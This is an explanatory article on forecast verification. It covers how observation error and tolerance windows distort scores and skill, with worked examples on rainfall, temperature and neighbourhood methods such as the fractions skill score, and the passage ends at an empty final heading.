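# How tolerance for uncertain observations can inflate measured forecast skill

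## Forecast scores, skill and imperfect observations

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what later happened and scores them. Weather services do it routinely, and the same arithmetic works for forecasts of epidemics, earthquakes and elections. The record of what happened always contains some error, so to be fair to good forecasters, evaluators often loosen the target, for instance by counting a forecast as correct if it is close to the recorded value. But a looser target is easier for everyone to hit, including a forecaster who knows nothing, and some ways of loosening it reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe.

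The *true value* is what actually happened, though nobody may ever know it exactly. The *recorded value* is the measurement or official figure against which evaluators score the forecast. The *observation error* is the difference between the two. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a working group of meteorologists, lists several sources of this error besides faulty instruments: sampling error, errors of representativeness (one rain gauge standing in for a whole district) and changes introduced when analysts adjust the data to match the scale of the forecast.

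### Scores and skill

A *scoring rule* is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome has been recorded. The rules below are penalties, so lower scores are better, and evaluators average them over many forecasts. In each rule, y is the recorded value.

For a forecast that is a single number f, the usual choice is the squared error:

(f − y)²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and observations. Its square root, the root-mean-square error, has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

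For the probability p of a yes-or-no event, the Brier score applies the same idea, with y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(p − y)²

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the recorded outcome:

−log p(y)

It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The continuous ranked probability score compares a whole forecast distribution with one recorded number:

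∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the recorded value y is at most x and 0 otherwise. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the rule adds up the Brier score for the event "the value is at most x" over every x. It is the most popular rule in meteorology for quantities such as temperature.

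A raw score says little by itself, because some things are easy to forecast. A *skill score* therefore measures how much of the gap between a simple *reference forecast* and perfection a forecast closes:

skill = (forecast's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score)

A perfect forecast gets a skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. Common references are the long-run average (climatology) and persistence, the prediction that the latest conditions will continue. The long-run average is a *constant forecast*, meaning the same prediction every time. A *no-skill predictor* is a constant or random predictor that uses no information about the case at hand.

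A skill score always depends on the choice of reference forecast, and a high percentage of correct forecasts need not mean any skill. The classic example is the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing twice daily for regions of the United States in 1884. In the table that the JWGFVR guide reproduces, Finley got 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts right, or 96.6%. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. With that constant forecast as the reference, Finley's skill in percent correct is (2708 − 2752)/(2803 − 2752), or −0.86. But he correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and against a reference that predicts tornadoes at random but as often as he did, the same forecasts have a skill of about +0.36.

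### Honest reports and hedging

Scores also give forecasters a reason to say one thing rather than another. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Under the Brier score, the penalty to expect from reporting p is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

and this is smallest at p = 0.7, the honest report. Now replace the square with the plain distance |p − y|. The expected penalty becomes 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling as p rises. Honesty costs 0.42 and a report of 100% costs 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty that he or she does not have.

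A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for reporting distribution P when the forecaster believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. The Brier, logarithmic and continuous ranked probability scores are all strictly proper. Squared error works similarly for single-number forecasts, since reporting the mean of the forecaster's distribution minimises the expected squared error.

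The *optimal report* for a given belief is the forecast with the best expected score under that belief. Its standard technical name is the Bayes act (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018, *Properization*). Under a strictly proper rule, the optimal report is the belief itself. Under the absolute error |p − y|, it is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below. Working out the optimal report is the most direct way to see which forecasts a modified scoring rule rewards.

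A forecaster *hedges* if the stated probability differs from the believed one. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, take this definition from a 1967 paper by Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein. Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, likewise defines hedging as a difference between judgement and forecast. In everyday use, to hedge is to be vague or to bet on both sides, but here the term also covers being too definite, as when the forecaster above says 100% while believing 70%. Hedging matters for verification when a forecaster does it because it gives a better expected score than reporting the belief.

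Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, a set of lecture slides, found two opposite-sounding remarks in the Murphy and Epstein paper. One is that meteorologists should not hedge. The other is that a meteorologist whose forecasts face a particular scoring system "can, and should, be expected to" hedge for the best possible score. Both can stand if the score makes hedging unprofitable, which is what propriety guarantees for probability forecasts. (Equitable scores, which give all constant forecasts the same expected value, guard against a different trick.)

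Propriety matters even when a computer program makes the forecasts and no one has a motive to misreport them. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) argues that an improper score is internally inconsistent, because it can rank forecast P above forecast Q even when the outcomes are drawn from Q. Anyone who uses such a score to choose or tune a model will be led towards the wrong one.

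A skill score built from a proper score may not be proper itself. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the Brier skill score stays proper if the reference comes from separate data. If evaluators instead compute the reference, a long-run average, from the sample they are scoring, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample.

### What observation error does to a score

Every formula above uses the recorded value, because it is the only one available, and most evaluators treat it as the truth. The JWGFVR guide acknowledges that meteorologists mostly ignore errors in the observations, "rightly or wrongly", and that this causes little trouble while those errors are much smaller than the forecast errors. This justification weakens as forecasts improve, because their errors get closer in size to the observation errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac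 and Naveau, 2021) also describes work on the problem as rare.

Mittermaier and Stephenson, in *Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty* (2015), measured the error that comes from mistimed temperature readings. British weather stations typically take the hourly reading ten minutes before the hour, while the forecast is for the hour itself. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, also keeps readings for every minute, so the two researchers could measure how much the temperature changes in those ten minutes. Using data from seven British sites between August 2012 and June 2013, they computed the difference between temperatures m minutes apart. The average size of that difference is the error a perfect forecast would still show when scored against a reading mistimed by m minutes.

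They report errors of 0.16 to 0.44 K for a ten-minute gap (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), with larger values inland and in the warmer seasons. They divide the error into the regular daily rise and fall of temperature, which a statistical correction could in principle remove, and irregular fluctuation from passing clouds, fronts and turbulence. At Heathrow in June 2013 the total error was 0.22 K, of which 0.13 K was irregular and so irreducible.

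Those numbers are small, but the forecast errors were small too. Over 2014, the Met Office's statistically corrected temperature forecasts for Heathrow had a mean absolute error of 0.6 to 0.8 K at lead times of 6 to 33 hours. About 15% of the six-hour forecasts fell within 0.1 K of the reading. That is roughly the error of the instrument, so in those cases nobody can tell whether the forecast or the observation was slightly wrong.

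Bowler (2008), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification of MOGREPS*, studied the Met Office's short-range ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts whose spread indicates uncertainty. Observation error cut the ensemble's apparent skill by around one day of lead time, which is how far ahead a forecast looks. The forecasts looked about as good as forecasts made a day earlier would have looked against perfect observations. The effect was typically largest at short lead times, where the forecasts' own errors are smallest. Both this result and the temperature study are historical measurements of particular Met Office systems, so the exact sizes of the effects need not apply to current forecasts.

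The mechanism is easy to derive for squared error. Let t be the true value and y = t + e the recorded one. Assume that the error e averages zero, has variance w, and is independent of both the truth and the forecast. Let M be the forecast's mean squared error against the truth. Writing E for an average over many cases, the measured error is

E(f − y)² = E(f − t)² − 2E[(f − t)e] + E(e²) = M + w

The middle term vanishes because e is independent of everything else and averages zero. The same w lands on the reference forecast, whose mean squared error goes from R to R + w. A perfect forecast would score zero against the truth, so true skill is (R − M)/R. If evaluators keep zero as the perfect score, measured skill is

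[(R + w) − (M + w)] / (R + w) = (R − M)/(R + w)

The top of the fraction is unchanged and the bottom has grown. With R = 1, M = 0.25 and w = 0.25, skill falls from 0.75 to 0.60. Other forecasts fare as follows, with R and w the same:

| Forecast's true squared error M | Measured squared error | True skill | Measured skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (perfect) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
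| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 (same as the reference) | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every skill score shrinks by the same factor, R/(R + w), here 0.8. The perfect forecast loses the most points and can never score above 0.80. The case for tolerance is that it is unfair to mark down a forecaster who was right about the world for somebody else's measurement error. But the noise does not change the expected order of the forecasts, and a forecast with no skill still scores zero. Ignoring this kind of error therefore makes good forecasts look worse than they are but does not, on average, make bad ones look good.

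That reassurance holds only if the observation errors are independent of the forecast errors, and sometimes they aren't. Meteorologists often score forecasts against an *analysis*, a gridded estimate of the atmosphere that blends observations with a recent forecast, and the analysis can share the forecast's mistakes. The middle term in the derivation is then not zero and can make the measured error smaller than the true one. Bowler (2007), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, found signs of this in wind forecasts, which scored better against the analysis than against balloon measurements, even after a correction for the balloons' error. Either the assumed balloon error was too small or the analysis and forecast errors were correlated. A fitted model estimated that correlation at 0.83 for 12-hour forecasts and 0.33 for 72-hour forecasts.

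Such dependence can also change how forecasters rank. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, scored machine-learned and physics-based ensembles on record-breaking heat in 2022, using two standard gridded datasets as the truth. One contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases and the other about 796,000, but only about 317,000 were in both. The machine-learned models were clearly better when scored against the dataset used to start and fine-tune them. Results were mixed with the other dataset, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records in the 72-hour forecasts. The machine-learned models were ahead again when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, and also when the scores under either dataset were corrected for error. Together, these results make their advantage fairly convincing,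 but either gridded dataset alone would have been weak evidence for it.

### Ways of allowing for the error

Suppose a forecaster predicts 20.4 °C and a thermometer reads 20.0 °C, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 0.5 °C. Evaluators can allow for the thermometer's error in four broad ways.

Evaluators can allow for uncertain observations by using a *tolerance window*, a range of values, times or places around the recorded one within which a forecast counts as correct. With a window of half a degree either way, a forecast of 20.4 °C counts as correct if the recorded temperature is 20 °C.

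Verifiers can treat an observation of 20.0 °C as a normal distribution with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. They then score the forecast by how closely it matches the distribution, or average its score over it.

Evaluators can add the observation error to the forecast and leave the observation unchanged. If the forecast for the true temperature is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the observation error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the matching forecast for the *reading* has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 °C. Statisticians call this operation *convolution*. It gives the distribution of a quantity after independent random error is added to it.

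Or they can correct the score. In the squared-error example, subtracting w = 0.25 from both measured errors raises the skill from 0.60 back to 0.75.

The last two options need an estimate of the observation error, and the second also needs one for its curve to be meaningful. According to Bowler's slides, this estimate is difficult to obtain. A tolerance window needs only a width, which anyone can choose without knowing the error.

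## How a wider tolerance raises the score of a weak or constant forecast

Weather services usually choose a round number as the tolerance. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology counts a forecast as accurate if it comes within 2 °C of the recorded temperature, 5 knots of the wind speed or half a metre of the wave height (*Forecast accuracy*). In 2025–26, 91.0% of its next-day forecasts of maximum temperature were accurate, along with 90.6% of its wind forecasts and 87.3% of its wave forecasts. The Met Office uses the same limits for temperature and wind, and reported 95% accuracy for its one-day forecasts of maximum temperature in spring 2026. Commercial forecasters use such tolerances too. *Quality of Weather Forecasts* (Mailier, Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2006) surveyed British forecast companies and their customers, and the quality measures they reported included "proportion within tolerance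 interval".

Neither weather service compares these percentages with the score of a reference forecast, so readers cannot tell how much skill they represent. The meteorologist Tom Saunders made this point in a 2025 article for ABC News. The Bureau's figure was also 91% that year, and Saunders thought people in Darwin could probably match it by assuming tomorrow's maximum will equal the long-term average.

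A fixed window is still useful for tracking one service over time. The Bureau's hit rate for next-day maximum temperature rose from about 88% to 91% in a decade, and since the window stayed the same, the most likely reason is better forecasts. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Understanding forecast accuracy and verification* (2026) also reports a gain of more than a day of lead time over that decade. It is a mistake, though, to read the percentage as skill or to compare percentages from different windows.

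### Two poor forecasts, four windows

Suppose outcomes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A constant forecaster always predicts 0. A weak forecaster knows a little about each case, so its forecasts vary, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 1 for the constant forecaster. Suppose also, for now, that the recorded values contain no error, which isolates the effect of the window.

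If a forecaster's errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the chance of landing within c of the outcome is

2Φ(c/s) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives the following hit rates, meaning the share of forecasts inside the window:

| Window | Constant forecast | Weak forecast | Gap in percentage points | Weak forecast's skill over the constant one |
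| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.25 | 19.7% | 21.9% | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| ±0.5 | 38.3% | 42.1% | 3.9 | 0.06 |
| ±1 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 5.1 | 0.16 |
| ±2 | 95.4% | 97.4% | 1.9 | 0.42 |

A wider tolerance raises every forecaster's hit rate. The constant forecaster goes from hitting one time in five to more than 19 times in 20, even though the forecast hasn't changed. Forecasts drawn at random from the climate's distribution would go from a hit rate of 14.0% to 84.3%.

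The windows in the table are in units of the climate's standard deviation, which explains the Darwin result. Where daily maxima have a standard deviation of 4 °C, a 2 °C window corresponds to the ±0.5 row, and the constant forecast hits 38.3% of the time. Where the standard deviation is 1 °C, the same window corresponds to the ±2 row, and the constant forecast hits 95.4% of the time. If the variation is normal, forecasting the long-term average every day scores 91% wherever the standard deviation is about 1.2 °C. The same tolerance is therefore much easier to meet in some places than in others, and a national percentage averages over these differences.

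Evaluators who widen the window to allow for observation error face the same problem. With the error variance of 0.25 used earlier (a standard deviation of 0.5), the window has to be ±1 for a perfect forecast to count as correct about 95% of the time. The constant forecast, which contains no information, then counts as correct 62.9% of the time. This is slightly below the 68.3% in the table because observation error spreads out the recorded values.

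People don't always compare hit rates with those of a reference forecast. If they did, this would matter little, though the comparison can also go wrong.

### A strict window for the reference, a loose one for the forecast

Suppose an evaluator scores the reference at ±0.25 and the forecast at ±1. This could happen innocently, for instance if the reference figure comes from an older study with a stricter standard. Let both be the constant forecast. Its skill is then

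(0.6827 − 0.1974) / (1 − 0.1974) = 0.60

The constant forecast appears to have closed 60% of the gap between its own score and a perfect score. This gain is entirely an artefact of using different windows on the two sides of the comparison. With the same window on both sides, the numerator of the skill score is zero, so the skill is also zero.

Wheatcroft (2019) warns in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that skill scores based on different measures of accuracy are not directly comparable, even though they share a scale. Hit rates at ±0.25 and ±1 are different measures, and here a single skill score combines them. This is the crudest error in this section and the easiest to prevent, as long as the evaluator states which window was used for each hit rate.

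A mismatched reference can also make forecasts with no skill appear skillful, even when the window is the same. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Temperatures vary around α on one island and −α on the other, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate. When they pooled the islands and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero, three standard measures showed positive skill, which grew with α. The pooled reference gave a 50% chance on both islands, so the random forecasts got credit for the difference between the islands' climates.

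The same thing happens with a tolerance window. Suppose α is 1, the window is ±1, and forecasters on each island always predict the local average. Their forecasts hit 68.3% of the time, while a reference forecast of 0, the average across both islands, hits 47.7%. The local forecasts therefore have a skill of 0.39, although they never predict any change in the weather. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately, which would also remove this effect from a national hit rate.

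### The same window for both

The last column of the table has neither fault, because it compares the weak forecast with the constant one using the same window in the same climate. The forecasts are identical in all four rows, yet the weak forecast's skill rises from 0.03 to 0.42 as the tolerance widens. Its skill under squared error is 1 − 0.81/1 = 0.19, which doesn't depend on the tolerance.

The reason is the bottom of the fraction. Write H for the weak forecast's hit rate and K for the constant one's. Since a perfect forecast hits every time, skill is

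(H − K) / (1 − K) = 1 − (1 − H)/(1 − K)

so it depends only on the ratio of the two miss rates. At ±0.25 the constant forecast misses 80.3% of the time, and the gap of 2.1 points is a small part of that. At ±2 it misses only 4.6% of the time, and a slightly smaller gap of 1.9 points is 42% of what remains. The absolute advantage has shrunk, but the skill score is sixteen times as large.

The gap is widest, at about 5.1 points, for a window of roughly ±0.95, and shrinks as the window narrows or widens from there. But skill approaches 0 as the window narrows and 1 as it widens, so an evaluator who is free to choose the width can give this same forecast any skill score between 0 and 1.

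In the Met Office's figures for spring 2026, the larger gap in accuracy does not go with the larger skill. Maximum temperature forecasts were accurate 95% of the time at one day and 77% at five days, while minimum temperature forecasts were accurate 86% and 59% of the time. With the five-day forecast as the reference for the one-day forecast, the gap is larger for minimum temperature, at 27 points against 18. Skill divides the gap by the reference forecast's shortfall from 100%, and it is larger for maximum temperature, at 18/23 or 0.78, against 27/41 or 0.66.

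Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between two forecasters' scores rather than their ratio, partly because dividing by an estimated quantity introduces a bias in small samples. If two forecasters are equally accurate, with independent normal errors, the expected squared-error skill of one over the other is 1 − N/(N − 2) after N forecasts. For 20 forecasts this is −0.11, although it should be zero. The difference doesn't have this bias and is harder to inflate with a wide window, though it still depends on the width, as the table shows.

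Wide windows make the sampling problem worse because misses become rare. In a year of daily forecasts with a ±2 window, the constant forecaster would miss about 17 times and the weak one about 10. Three more misses by the weak forecaster would lower its skill from about 0.41 to 0.24, and three fewer would raise it to 0.59.

The 0.42 is accurate in that the weak forecaster does avoid 42% of the errors larger than two standard deviations. For someone who loses money only on very large errors, this may be the most relevant number in the table. It becomes misleading when people treat it as the forecast's general skill or compare it with a rival's score at another width. Equal windows still ensure that the constant forecast in this example cannot show any skill over itself, though a different constant forecast might.

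### The best number to report

If outcomes are normally distributed around 0, the best constant forecast is 0. The bell curve is symmetrical around a single peak, so its centre scores best with a window of any width, and also under squared or absolute error. For lopsided or two-peaked distributions, the window changes which constant scores best.

Let F(x) be the forecaster's probability that the outcome is at most x. For a quantity that varies continuously, reporting x with a window of ±c scores a hit with probability

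F(x + c) − F(x − c)

The optimal report is the x that makes this largest. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that, in general, this x is the midpoint of the *modal interval* of length 2c, which is the interval of that length containing the most probability. If the probability density is smooth, it has the same height at both ends of the interval, because otherwise shifting the interval towards the higher end would capture more probability. As the interval narrows, the optimal report moves towards the mode, the single most likely value. Under squared error, the optimal report is the mean, and under absolute error it is the median.

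Daily rainfall is a good test because it is so lopsided. Suppose that a day is dry with probability 0.6, and that the rain on a wet day follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm, so that small amounts are the most common and large ones progressively rarer. The overall mean is 0.4 × 5 = 2 mm. With a window of ±1 mm, a forecaster who says the same thing every day can expect these hit rates:

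- Reporting 0 mm hits when there is at most 1 mm of rain, with probability 0.6 + 0.4(1 − e^(−1/5)), or 67.3%.
- Reporting 1 mm hits when there is at most 2 mm, with probability 0.6 + 0.4(1 − e^(−2/5)), or 73.2%.
- Reporting the mean of 2 mm hits only between 1 and 3 mm, with probability 0.4(e^(−1/5) − e^(−3/5)), or 10.8%.

The best constant forecast is 1 mm, because it is the largest value whose ±1 mm window still includes the dry days. It is not the mean, the median or the most likely amount. With a window of ±2 mm the best constant forecast would be 2 mm, and with ±5 mm it would be 5 mm. In this climate the best constant forecast always equals the half-width of the window, so the evaluator's choice of tolerance determines it.

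The reference forecast is often the long-run mean. Against it, a forecast of 1 mm every day has a skill of (0.732 − 0.108)/(1 − 0.108), or 0.70, even though both forecasts are constant and are scored with the same window. Under squared error, the 1 mm forecast is slightly worse than the mean, with a skill of −0.06. So equal tolerance does not guarantee that a constant forecast shows no skill. The reference also has to be the best constant forecast for that window. All three constant forecasts in the list are no-skill predictors, yet their scores range from 10.8% to 73.2%.

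A well-informed forecaster scores badly here. Suppose someone knows each evening whether it will rain the next day, but not how much, and forecasts the mean for that kind of day, which is 0 mm for dry days and 5 mm for wet ones.

| Report | Hits within ±1 mm | Mean absolute error (mm) | Mean squared error (mm²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mm every day (the median) | 67.3% | 2.00 | 20 |
| 1 mm every day | 73.2% | 2.27 | 17 |
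| 2 mm every day (the mean) | 10.8% | 2.68 | 16 |
| 0 mm before dry days, 5 mm before wet days | 65.9% | 1.47 | 10 |

The informed forecaster is clearly the best by either ordinary error measure, but gets fewer hits than both "always 0 mm" and "always 1 mm". On wet days the most likely 2 mm range is still 0 to 2 mm, so the best forecast is 1 mm, which is also a hit on dry days. Knowing exactly which days will be wet therefore does not raise the best achievable hit rate, because the informed forecaster can do no better than forecast 1 mm every day and tie with the constant forecaster at 73.2%.

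That extreme result depends on the exponential shape. If wet days clustered around 10 mm, a forecaster who anticipated them could score extra hits by forecasting 10 mm. But small amounts of rain are common in many real climates, so the problem can also occur in practice.

Gneiting found similar reversals without any window. In a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew the process that generated the prices reported the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, though the statistician had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median instead had an absolute error of only 0.86, because the median minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes expected squared error.

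Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring formula in advance or naming the quantity wanted, such as the mean, and choosing a score for which that quantity is the optimal report. This would stop well-informed forecasters from losing by accident. In the rain example, though, announcing the window only raises the informed forecaster from 65.9% to a tie, and does so by removing everything useful from the forecast. Asking for the mean and scoring it with squared error works better here.

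Naming the quantity that a hit count does test makes plain how narrow it is. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that the hit count is essentially the only score under which the midpoint of the modal interval is always the optimal report and nothing else does as well. Means and medians each have a whole family of suitable scores. So a hit count at ±1 mm is a sound test of forecasts of one unusual quantity, the midpoint of the likeliest 2 mm range, and a count at ±2 mm tests forecasts of another. Neither is a rough version of squared error. There is nothing dishonest about reporting such a midpoint if everyone knows what it is, but most people who read "1 mm" in a forecast will take it as an estimate of how much rain to expect. (Windows on probability forecasts distort reports in a related way, as the influenza forecasting contest showed.)

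The shape of the window matters as well as its width. Gneiting discusses a proposal by Henderson, Jones and Stare for predicting how long patients will live, in which a forecast counts as accurate if it is within a factor of two. A prediction of two months would be right if the patient died between one and four months later. If a patient's survival time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months, the forecast most likely to count as accurate under this rule is about 11.1 months, with a 47% chance of a hit. With a window of three months either way, it is 3 months, with a 39% chance. The doctor's beliefs about the patient are the same in both cases, and the median survival time, 8.3 months, is not the best forecast in either.

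When a distribution has two peaks, widening the window can move the best report from a likely value to a very unlikely one. Wheatcroft mentions the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone, where the wait between eruptions tends to be short or long. Suppose, for illustration, that the wait is equally likely to be around 60 or around 90 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. With a window of ±10 minutes, the best report is one of the peaks, which hits about 48% of the time. With ±20 minutes, the best report is 75 minutes, which hits 84% of the time because the window covers most of both peaks. Yet the chance of an eruption within a minute of the 75-minute mark is only about 0.2%.

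### When the window is as wide as the climate

If the window keeps widening, all forecasters eventually have the same hit rate. Suppose the maximum temperature at a site always lies between 28 and 36 °C. With a window of ±4 °C, a forecast of 32 °C every day is always counted as correct. With ±8 °C, so is any forecast between 28 and 36 °C, including one picked at random or a forecast of 36 °C on a day that reaches only 28 °C. Every such forecast has a hit rate of 100%, and skill is undefined because its formula gives 0/0.

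A normal distribution has no such limits, so the hit rates approach 100% without reaching it. At ±3 standard deviations, the constant forecast from the first table hits 99.7% of the time and the weak one 99.9%. The hit rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, or about one forecast in 540, but the weak forecast's skill is 0.68.

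## The case for counting near misses as hits

Meteorologists had a good reason for adopting wide tolerances, even though they inflate the scores of weak forecasts. Exact matching can give a detailed, useful forecast a worse score than a vague one. In *Assessing high resolution forecasts using fuzzy verification methods*, Ebert (2007) compared two forecasts of one day's rain around Sydney in March 2004, one from a model with 5 km grid cells and the other from a global model with 100 km cells. The detailed forecast had a root-mean-square error of 13.0, compared with 4.6 for the coarse one. Ebert asked the audience which forecast they would rather use.

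Ebert (2009), in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, bases the argument on how people use forecasts. Forecasters don't take a detailed rain map literally. They may know from experience that a model usually places rain to within 40 to 70 km and times it to within an hour or two, and they allow for that. Someone preparing a flood warning for a city needs to know that heavy rain is coming, and the exact suburb matters less. If nobody would act differently because of a 5 km error, there is little reason to penalise it.

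### The double penalty

Suppose rain falls only in cell 5 of a row of ten grid cells, and the model predicts it only in cell 6. Comparing forecast and observation cell by cell gives two errors, a miss in cell 5 and a false alarm in cell 6. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. A forecast of no rain anywhere gets only the miss, so it has fewer errors than the forecast that put the shower one cell off. A forecast that puts the shower in cell 10 also gets two errors, so cell-by-cell matching scores a near miss no better than a distant one.

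Counting errors cell by cell can also push forecasters to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a shower will hit exactly one of four cells, all equally likely. Naming one cell produces no errors a quarter of the time and two errors otherwise, or 1.5 on average. Predicting no rain always produces one error. The forecaster therefore scores better on average by predicting no rain, despite knowing that this is wrong.

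Squared error has a similar effect on rainfall amounts. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, breaks the mean squared error of a forecast map into

(difference in means)² + s_f² + s_y² − 2r·s_f·s_y

where s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecast and recorded values across the map, and r is the correlation between them. If r is positive, this is smallest when s_f = r·s_y, so unless the correlation is perfect, a map that is smoother than the real weather scores best. Let s_y be 1, r be 0.5 and the means be equal. A forecast as variable as the real weather then has an error of 1, which is no better than predicting the average everywhere. Halving its variability cuts the error to 0.75. Antonio notes that training machine-learned weather models on squared error encourages overly smooth forecasts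 for this reason.

Probability forecasts are an alternative to tolerance. The forecaster with four equally likely cells could give each a 25% chance of rain. The Brier scores, where lower is better, then add up to 3 × 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.75, compared with 1 for "no rain" and an average of 1.5 for naming one cell. But the probabilities usually come from an ensemble, and Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, expected ensembles of very detailed forecasts to require too much computing power for several years. They had one rain map per model run and wanted to find the scale at which people could trust it.

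### Comparing neighbourhoods instead of cells

*Neighbourhood verification*, also known as fuzzy verification, compares forecasts with observations inside a window of space or time. Ebert combined twelve such methods into one framework in 2008. The evaluator moves a window across the map and computes a score, then repeats this with larger windows and different rain thresholds. Some methods count a forecast as good if it has the right average rainfall in the window, while others count it as good if it predicts at least one event near an observed one.

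The best known is the *fractions skill score* (FSS), which Roberts and Lean developed at the Met Office. The evaluator picks a threshold, such as 4 mm of rain, and marks every cell that exceeds it as wet, both in the forecast and on the radar map. For a square n cells wide around each cell, P_f is the fraction of cells that are wet in the forecast and P_o the fraction that are wet on the radar map. The score is

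FSS = 1 − Σ(P_f − P_o)² / (ΣP_f² + ΣP_o²)

with the sums running over all the squares. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete mismatch scores 0. In one of Roberts and Lean's illustrations, the central cell of a 5 × 5 square is wet on the radar map and dry in the forecast. But both versions of the square contain six wet cells, so both fractions are 6/25 and the forecast counts as correct over that area.

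In the row of ten cells, a window three cells wide gives these fractions (they are zero in the cells not shown):

| Cell | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed fraction | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast fraction | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2/9, and the squares of the six non-zero fractions add up to 6/9, so the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. A forecast of "no rain" scores 0 with a window of any width, so the forecaster who predicted the shower now scores higher. More generally, a forecast that puts a single shower d cells off scores 1 − d/n with a window n cells wide, as long as n is at least d.

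A method by Frédéric Atger, which Ebert also describes, makes the forecaster pay for a wide window. It counts a hit if the model predicts rain anywhere in the window around a wet cell, but it also counts a false alarm if the model predicts rain anywhere in the window around a dry cell. The evaluator can then subtract the share of dry cells with false alarms from the share of wet cells with hits. For the shower that is one cell off, the two methods give:

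| Window width in cells | Fractions skill score | Dry cells with a false alarm | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 of 9 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 of 9 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4 of 9 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 6 of 9 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 8 of 9 | 0.11 |

The fractions skill score keeps rising as the window widens, and it approaches 1 if the forecast has the right number of wet cells, wherever they are. Atger's method gives its best score with the three-cell window, and widening it further doesn't raise the score. In Ebert's test on 42 days of Australian rainfall, the best window was small for light rain and larger for heavy rain, whose location is harder to forecast exactly.

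A forecast that scores poorly cell by cell can do well on a neighbourhood score. Ebert examined a seven-hour forecast of thunderstorm rain near Brisbane in November 2008 that a local forecaster would have found extremely useful. Its equitable threat score, a cell-by-cell measure that corrects for lucky hits and has a maximum of 1, was 0.27 for light rain and 0.15 for rain above 10 mm an hour. By the fractions skill score, a neighbourhood score, the forecast was useful at every scale for light rain and from 45 km upwards for the heavier rain. Ebert chose this case because the forecast looked good, so it shows that the score can match a forecaster's judgement, but not that it can distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

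Roberts and Lean provide better evidence. On 27 April 2004, all three of their models put the rain in the wrong place, and the forecasts reached the standard for usefulness only at scales of 160 to 180 km. On 3 August 2004, the forecasts looked right and reached the standard at 15 to 40 km. Across 40 forecasts of the wettest 5% of the map, a model with 1 km cells reached the standard at 65 km and one with 12 km cells at 84 km. The models differed little at the scale of a single 5 km verification cell, so in this case the tolerance revealed an improvement that exact matching would have hidden.

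Neighbourhoods also allow for some error in the observations, since moving a wet cell slightly on the radar map barely changes the fractions in a large window. Roberts and Lean tested the effect of such errors by multiplying or dividing the radar rainfall by random factors of up to two, adding a false patch of heavy rain and shifting the whole map by two cells. They used the largest resulting changes in the score as error bars.

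### How high is high enough?

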